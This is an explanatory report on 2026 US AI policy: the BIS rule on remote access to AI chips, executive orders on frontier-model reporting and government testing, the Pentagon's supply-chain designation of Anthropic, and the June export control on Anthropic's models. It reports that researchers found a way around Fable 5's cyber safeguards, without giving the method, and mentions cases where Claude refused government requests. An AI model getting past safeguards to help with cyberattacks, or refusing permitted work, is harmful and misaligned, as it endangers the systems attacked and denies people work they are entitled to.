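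Its main provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Only the chips that those companies can use count towards the limit, and BIS calls their combined TPP "aggregate TPP". A data centre in Frankfurt with 50,000 H100s doesn't trigger the requirement by renting 500 of them to Chinese customers.

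An operator can't stay under the limit by spreading connected chips over several buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS counts separate sites as one if networks connect them into a single pool of computing. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing that serves Chinese customers separate from the rest.

Using a middleman doesn't avoid the limit either. The licence requirement covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted company. Holland & Knight notes that BIS reads this to include a customer from another country who trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies it with one. A Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a client in Beijing could put the data centre it rents from over the limit. BIS ignores a small share of American parts in many foreign-made products, but not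 here if the company re-exporting the product has reason to know of the restricted use.

An exporter must get customer records from a foreign data centre that show whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. Law firms disagree about what happens if the data centre can't or won't answer. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight think that BIS will presume the exporter knows of a prohibited use, so it would need a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls a missing answer a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve, as does National Law Review. On that reading, an exporter could still ship if it found convincing evidence elsewhere, though neither reading lets it rely on not having asked.

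Suppliers that don't need a licence must tell the recipient that it will need one if it later uses the chips to serve restricted companies above the limit. The licence requirement applies to whoever has the chips at the time, even if they had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that the limit also applies to data centres that American companies run abroad.

The exemption for recommender systems is narrow. BIS defines them as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese online shop could rent 10,000 H100s in Frankfurt to decide which shoes to show each visitor, if the exporter reported the arrangement to BIS. If it also used the chips to write product descriptions, it would lose the exemption, because BIS excludes any system that generates new content.

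BIS's licensing policy has an odd result for Chinese companies outside China. If a Chinese company wants to buy chips for its own data centre in Frankfurt, for example, BIS presumes denial, but if it wants to rent a minority share of someone else's data centre, BIS will judge the licence application case by case.

Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". The provision is unclear. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't say which prohibition the licence would lift. It also doesn't define the "significant" computing that triggers the deadline, though it seems to mean 12 million TPP.

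BIS also made a claim about past exports that may worry data-centre operators more than the deadline. An older provision requires a licence to export chips "for" a company from Macau or a D:5 country. In the November rule, BIS wrote that this had always covered chips bound for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing. For example, a data centre that opened in Thailand in 2025 with 500 H100s and rented 300 of them to a Chinese company would have about 7.9 million TPP, well under the new limit. By BIS's account, the exporter still broke the law if it shipped those chips without a licence, knowing who would use them. BIS advises companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's advice that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. The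 two could be reconciled if the advice was about the service and the older provision is about the shipment, but few exporters are likely to have seen that distinction at the time.

Chips now need a licence for any use in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS will consider how well each of these countries enforces its own export controls and works with American investigators. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt only if the supplier reports all shipments monthly. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS can add more countries and has threatened import restrictions on those that tolerate evasion. Malaysia had already announced that its data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use.

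Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates to this list, with an exception for certain pre-approved companies. In July 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the bureau moved the UAE out of group D:4, whose members need licences for AI chips, and let its government and some companies receive the chips without a licence. One reason BIS gave for the upgrade was the UAE's support for American military operations. The November rule seems to keep the licence requirement for everyone else in the country.

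### What 12 million TPP can do

A total of 12 million TPP equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 of its newer B200s. Press reports round the H100 figure to 750. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Real training runs get much less than this peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A cluster that averages 40% of its peak does 3 × 10^17 operations a second.

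To reach 10^26 operations, the size of training run that a 2023 executive order required developers to report, the cluster would need 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years. Using 8-bit numbers for most of the work would halve that. The same arithmetic gives rough times for some well-known models, using the figures that their developers published:

| Training run | Reported size | Time on 750 H100s |
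|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 operations | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s | 5 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 operations | 4 years |
| Run at the 2023 reporting threshold | 10^26 operations | 10.5 years |

So a Chinese company using a cluster just under the limit can't finish training a frontier model before the model is badly out of date. It could train something like DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best open models when it came out and took about two months to train on 2,048 chips.

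Most of what a company does with AI takes much less computing than that. It can, for example, take a model with public weights, train it further on its own data and run it for customers. If the cluster used H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s but more memory, it would have about 95 servers, each able to hold a full copy of DeepSeek-V3. That is probably enough to serve thousands of people at once.

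The limit is also more than enough for many military uses, so it is high if the aim is to keep Chinese military projects off American chips. Chang Guang, the Chinese satellite company, reportedly trained its image-analysis model on 16 A800s, which have a combined TPP of about 80,000, and the limit is 150 times higher. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", partly because the AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice as much in a year without a licence. The complaint is fair from the point of view of a data-centre operator, whose Chinese customers may want thousands of chips. However, the old allowance applied to purchases by any one buyer, whereas the new limit applies only to computing for companies from Macau and the embargoed countries.

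The limit also applies to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay under the limit at every one. It couldn't easily train one large model that way, since connecting the sites would probably make them a linked group. But it could run copies of a finished model at all ten, because the copies don't need to communicate.

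### Who wrote the rule, and whether BIS had the power

BIS's statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule surprised people who follow export controls. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the Commerce Department was finishing such a rule itself, so the department may have disagreed more about the timing or the details than about the principle.

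The dispute was already public when the rule came out. In the week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. On the day of the release, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times, and said he understood both sides. Trump left that day on a trip to Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren said that the main questions were how Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

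It isn't clear that BIS had the legal power to issue all of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act lets it control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, and renting out a chip doesn't obviously involve any of these. As WilmerHale argues, BIS itself seems to have doubted that it had the power, because it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the things it can control. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill, and the House passed it.

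BIS reaches rented computing by regulating the hardware rather than the service. New shipments are easier to control, because a rule that stops chips from going to a data centre with too many Chinese customers is an ordinary end-use control. Chips that are already installed are harder. BIS argues that an operator makes an in-country transfer when it starts using them for a prohibited purpose, even if the chips stay in place. The argument has some basis in the EAR, which define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a country. But the EAR had the same definition when BIS advised that cloud computing was outside its rules.

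The requirement that operators get a licence for customers they were already serving probably has the weakest legal basis, because the operators aren't exporting anything or changing how they use the chips. But BIS may not need a strong legal case. It can restrict an operator's future purchases under its ordinary powers, and a data centre that can't buy the next generation of Nvidia chips will soon have trouble keeping its customers.

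Suing BIS would be difficult, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. Congress could remove the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill was not yet law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse.

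## What have executive orders done to make AI a matter of national security?

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can force a company to act only if Congress has already given the president that power, and the next president can cancel it on their first day in office. Most AI orders since 2023 therefore assign work to agencies and ask companies to cooperate. President Biden's October 2023 order also required the largest AI developers to report to the government, but it lasted less than 15 months. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026, the harshest step against an AI company, began with two social media posts.

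### The 10^26 reporting threshold

Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to explain how it protected the training run and the model's weights from theft, and what its safety tests had found, but it didn't need permission to train or release the model. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the government could steer industry towards military production. The act also lets the president collect information about what American industry can supply for defence, and Biden used only this milder power.

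Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Biden set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Averaging 40% of that peak, a cluster could finish a reportable training run of 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

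Under a separate law on economic emergencies, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. This would have let officials monitor rented computing almost three years before BIS tried to limit it. The department proposed the cloud rule in January 2024 and a rule requiring regular reports from AI developers that September, but had finished neither when Biden left office.

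In October 2024 Biden added a national security memorandum, an instruction to defence and intelligence agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested before release. Biden told the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, to build classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks. He told the Energy Department to test for nuclear risks. All of this testing was voluntary for companies. President Trump's review of Biden's AI policies covered the memorandum, and Trump issued his own on the same subject in June 2026, so Biden's probably has little force left.

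### Repeal and export promotion in 2025

Trump revoked order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He used order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. Three days later he signed order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" the policy and required officials to review everything agencies had done under order 14110. The reporting duty ended, but the Defense Production Act didn't change, so a later president could bring the duty back.

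On 23 July 2025 Trump signed order 14320, which promotes exports of American AI. It created a programme in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a full package of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, and the government helps with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The reasoning is that countries that build on American systems won't come to depend on Chinese ones. The order is still in force and does not relax any export controls, because every package has to comply with the existing rules. The Commerce Department may therefore promote a sale in Brazil while BIS, one of its bureaus, decides whether the chips can go there.

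Trump also used national security to argue for less regulation. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, begins from the claim that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security". An order from the previous month told the Energy Department to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one system for AI research, according to *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). Neither order placed new duties on AI developers.

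### Order 14409: early access for the government

In 2026 the administration began to take an interest in AI models before their release. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks Trump was reacting to the risk that the newest models could help hackers (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). He was due to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, cut this to 30 days (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

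The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence, to develop classified tests of how well AI models can break into computer systems and to choose a threshold. A company can ask whether its model is above the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, and a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

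The company can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Trump wants organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to have such tools. The general public may wait longer, since the 30 days cover only the period before the release to partners. The government's role in choosing partners could matter commercially, because a bank with early access can repair its software before its competitors know what is wrong with theirs.

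Biden's threshold was based on the number of training operations, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Trump's is based on what the finished model can do, so it can cover a small model that is dangerous and exclude a large one that isn't. But a developer can't know in advance whether its model will cross the classified threshold.

Section 3(c) prohibits using section 3 of the order to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, including BIS's power over exports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that a model designated for its hacking abilities would be "a strong candidate" for export controls. In the same month, BIS used a letter to put two of Anthropic's models under export control.

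Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the institutions it creates, which could remain even if using them stops being voluntary. The Congressional Research Service compares covered models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which are dual-use goods that about 40 countries control together under the Wassenaar Arrangement. It also warns that the framework will miss models if major developers stay out or the NSA sets the criteria too narrowly, and that a government store of model details and security flaws would attract spies.

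The agencies had until 1 August to finish the tests and the framework. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the framework has worked since then, because the tests are classified and the order doesn't require the NSA to publish its designations or developers to disclose that they took part. The June letter may also have changed developers' incentives, which the Congressional Research Service suggested Congress look into. A company that shows the NSA a powerful model has some reason to fear that BIS will hear about it, although a company that hides one and is found out may fare worse.

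The rest of order 14409 is more conventional. It sets deadlines for strengthening federal computer systems, creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury where companies and agencies share software flaws, and directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI. The law firm McDermott sums up the change in the title of its analysis, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

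Three days later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to make the best AI models widely available to their staff, and to adopt only systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also tells them to help companies secure their data centres. The memorandum gives orders only to agencies, but companies that want to sell them AI systems will have to meet that standard.

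### The September accord

By autumn the White House had turned to what Trump called self-policing. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump described the accord as "morally binding". It contains no penalties, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, and mentions legislation only as something that may make sense over time.

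The law firm Crowell & Moring sees a legal risk in the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards, because competitors who agree on how to develop their products can break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

Trump also ordered the executive branch that day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint's *Trump signs 'morally binding' agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* quotes the order as directing that officials "will not acknowledge" the old term. The order can't change a statute, so agencies now use the new term in their documents while applying laws that contain the old one. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the new term. The definition could matter more than the renaming, because Congress might use it to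 decide which systems a future law covers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who decides how the military may use an AI model. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

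That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing laws weren't written for. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Biden had used that law to ask developers for information rather than to obtain their products. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

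Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws: 10 U.S.C. 3252, which is specific to the Pentagon, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers federal agencies generally. Congress wrote the first with hostile suppliers in mind, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions refer to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

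The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivery, leaving its worry about trust. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military can't plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

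In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the Pentagon-specific law covers sabotage by an "adversary" and that nobody had shown any reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The evidence included an email Michael sent to Anthropic's chief executive on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin issued a permanent injunction, but the Pentagon can still buy its AI from someone else.

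The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding Anthropic's FASCSA designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, and the majority read this as not requiring bad intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also relied on cases where Claude had refused government requests. One of those requests came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that FASCSA requires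 the same malicious intent as the other law, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Different wording in the two laws can explain why one designation fell and the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court concluded from the same events that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that, after the appeals court's ruling, FASCSA could apply to any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. The Pentagon has a fair concern about software that might refuse an order during a battle, but it could have dealt with that by choosing another supplier. The designation goes further because it can also keep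 Claude out of other companies' work for the Pentagon.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now the FASCSA designation stands. Mondaq advises contractors that they must remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

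### Who has to obey, and who gained a role

| Act | Legal basis | What it requires of companies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (October 2023) | Defense Production Act | Reports on training runs above 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 |
| Order 14320 (July 2025) | President's authority over agencies | Nothing, but they can apply for export support | In force |
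| Order 14409 (June 2026) | President's authority over agencies | Nothing, but they can offer early access | In force |
| White House accord (September 2026) | None | Nothing enforceable | In effect |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 (March 2026) | Pentagon procurement law | Exclusion of Anthropic from national security systems | Blocked by injunction |
| Designation under FASCSA (March 2026) | Federal procurement law | Removal of Anthropic products from Pentagon contract work, when directed | Upheld, rehearing request pending |

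No executive order now in force requires an AI developer to report a training run, submit to a test or delay a release. The government's compulsory powers over AI companies come from ordinary statutes on exports and procurement, and officials have used both against one American company in the same year. The voluntary framework may therefore be less voluntary than it appears, because a developer deciding whether to cooperate knows that the government can also restrict its exports by letter or drop it from defence contracts.

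The NSA has gained the most authority. In 2024 Biden told it to develop tests, and in 2026 Trump let its director decide which models count as covered. The Commerce Department's standards agency, which had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, has only a consulting role in the new framework. There is a good argument for the change, since the NSA knows more than any civilian agency about how real attacks work. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want to use the abilities it is supposed to judge. The Treasury has a leading role too, as it did in the November rule on rented computing.

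Security officials also have a large role in deciding future policy. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities by 1 February 2027. Its four leaders include the director of national intelligence and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

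## How was an AI model itself placed under export control in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. The company switched both off for everybody that night. The regulations already contained a control on exporting AI models, but BIS had never enforced it, and it would not have stopped anyone from using a chatbot.

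### The control on model weights

That older control came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS added an entry to the Commerce list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A model is closed when its developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only over the internet. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

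According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have presumed approval of licences for allied countries and companies based in them, and denial everywhere else. For example, a Japanese bank could have expected a licence to hold its own copy of a frontier model, while an Indian bank could have expected a refusal. Permanent employees of companies from allied countries needed no licence to work with the weights. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also lists it as a red flag when certain foreign-owned customers ask a cloud provider to help train a model that 4E091 would cover.

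The entry covered only models whose weights were private. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt because the EAR don't apply to "published" software and technology. The exemption was also practical because nobody can contain weights after a developer has posted them (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

BIS deleted 4E091 in the November 2026 rule on rented computing, according to Morrison Foerster. It also removed a companion foreign direct product rule for model weights, according to Holland & Knight. Since then, no entry on the Commerce list has named model weights.

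In June, though, 4E091 was still in the regulations, and Lutnick didn't use it. It would have helped him little, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights.

### Three letters in 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

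Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June (*Anthropic's Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter as requiring a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply.

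The requirement also covered deemed exports, so a French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices lost access, while a French colleague with a green card didn't need a licence. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. American companies with no foreign staff lost the models too, and National Law Review warned that some might not know which of their internal tools were calling Fable 5 automatically. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

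In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed under control, so for a few days a foreign engineer at an approved power company could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the general public could not use Fable 5, which had more. This odd arrangement makes some sense if officials were mainly worried about not knowing who the users were.

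Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He wrote in the third letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

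According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

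### What is in dispute

The government has never published its reasons. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick, writing on X, attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented by" the two models. The word "now" implies that the risk had changed since 12 June, so he wasn't conceding that the first letter had been a mistake.

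Most of what is public about the government's side comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyber weapon workable, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

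Anthropic describes the finding as narrow and minor. It says the model identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, including a Chinese one, several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

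Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But its account was specific enough for others to check, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. For Sacks's account to hold, the finding would have to be much worse than the one Anthropic describes, and nobody has published such a finding. It is also unclear whether officials asked for a fix first and how long they waited.

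Another explanation rests on a single source. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reporting that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

The government's motive is unclear. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court since the spring, and Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. That is consistent with a grudge, but also with the government having received a report about only one company's model.

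### Two legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, as BIS had done before with chip makers. Two provisions were supposed to support it, but there was no obvious precedent for applying either to a model.

The first was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A model counts as "technology" only if it is information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, notes that Lutnick never said which item, and that BIS had previously treated weights and source code as technology, but never a model as such. The word "models" does appear in the EAR's definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996.

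Section 4817 also requires consultation between agencies and public notice. *Office of Rep. Liccardo's Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains 12 questions that four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick on 18 June. The members asked whether the department had met these requirements and, if not, what allowed it to skip them. They also asked whether other models had the same capability. That question is central because a law about emerging technologies is an awkward basis for restricting two products of one company if its competitors sell something similar.

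The other ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, which covers "military-intelligence" end uses and end users in a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to one of these uses or users. Mayer Brown accepts that there was some basis for finding such a risk, given what these models can reportedly do. But Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that is-informed letters usually concern dealings with particular companies.

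The government could answer that Anthropic couldn't tell a Portuguese student from a Chinese intelligence officer pretending to be one, so only a worldwide rule would work. That is a reasonable argument about anonymous customers, but it doesn't explain why the letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company could identify.

The Harvard Law Review's essay on the case, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, suggests that Anthropic might also have used the exemption for widely distributed software. That seems a weaker defence, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but none of them had a copy.

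On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the model and its answers were information of a kind the government may not restrict. Lutnick withdrew the letter a week later, which probably made the case much less urgent.

### What crosses the border

If a programmer in Lisbon asks Fable 5 to find a mistake in her code, her question travels to Anthropic's servers, the model computes an answer, and the answer travels back. To call this an export, the government has to identify something that Anthropic sent to Portugal.

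Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest legal fit, because they are the technology itself. They are the least practical candidate, though, because they stay on the server. A control on them would mainly affect the foreign researchers inside Anthropic who work with them, and the company might need some of those researchers to repair the safeguards.

Lutnick's letter seems to treat access to the running model as the export. BIS rejected that idea for cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. The department would have to show that answering a question "releases" the model to the user. Harvard Law Review cites BIS's 2016 explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. The programmer in Lisbon never sees the model's weights,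 architecture or source code.

The government's best reply is the risk of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so it can't easily dismiss the danger. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for computers to run. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet BIS doesn't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy is imperfect, since distillation may be easier than reverse engineering. Even so, the risk of distillation would justify limits on customers who send millions of suspicious questions more readily than a ban on a programmer who sends one.

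The House also seems to have thought existing law didn't cover access, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to fill that gap.

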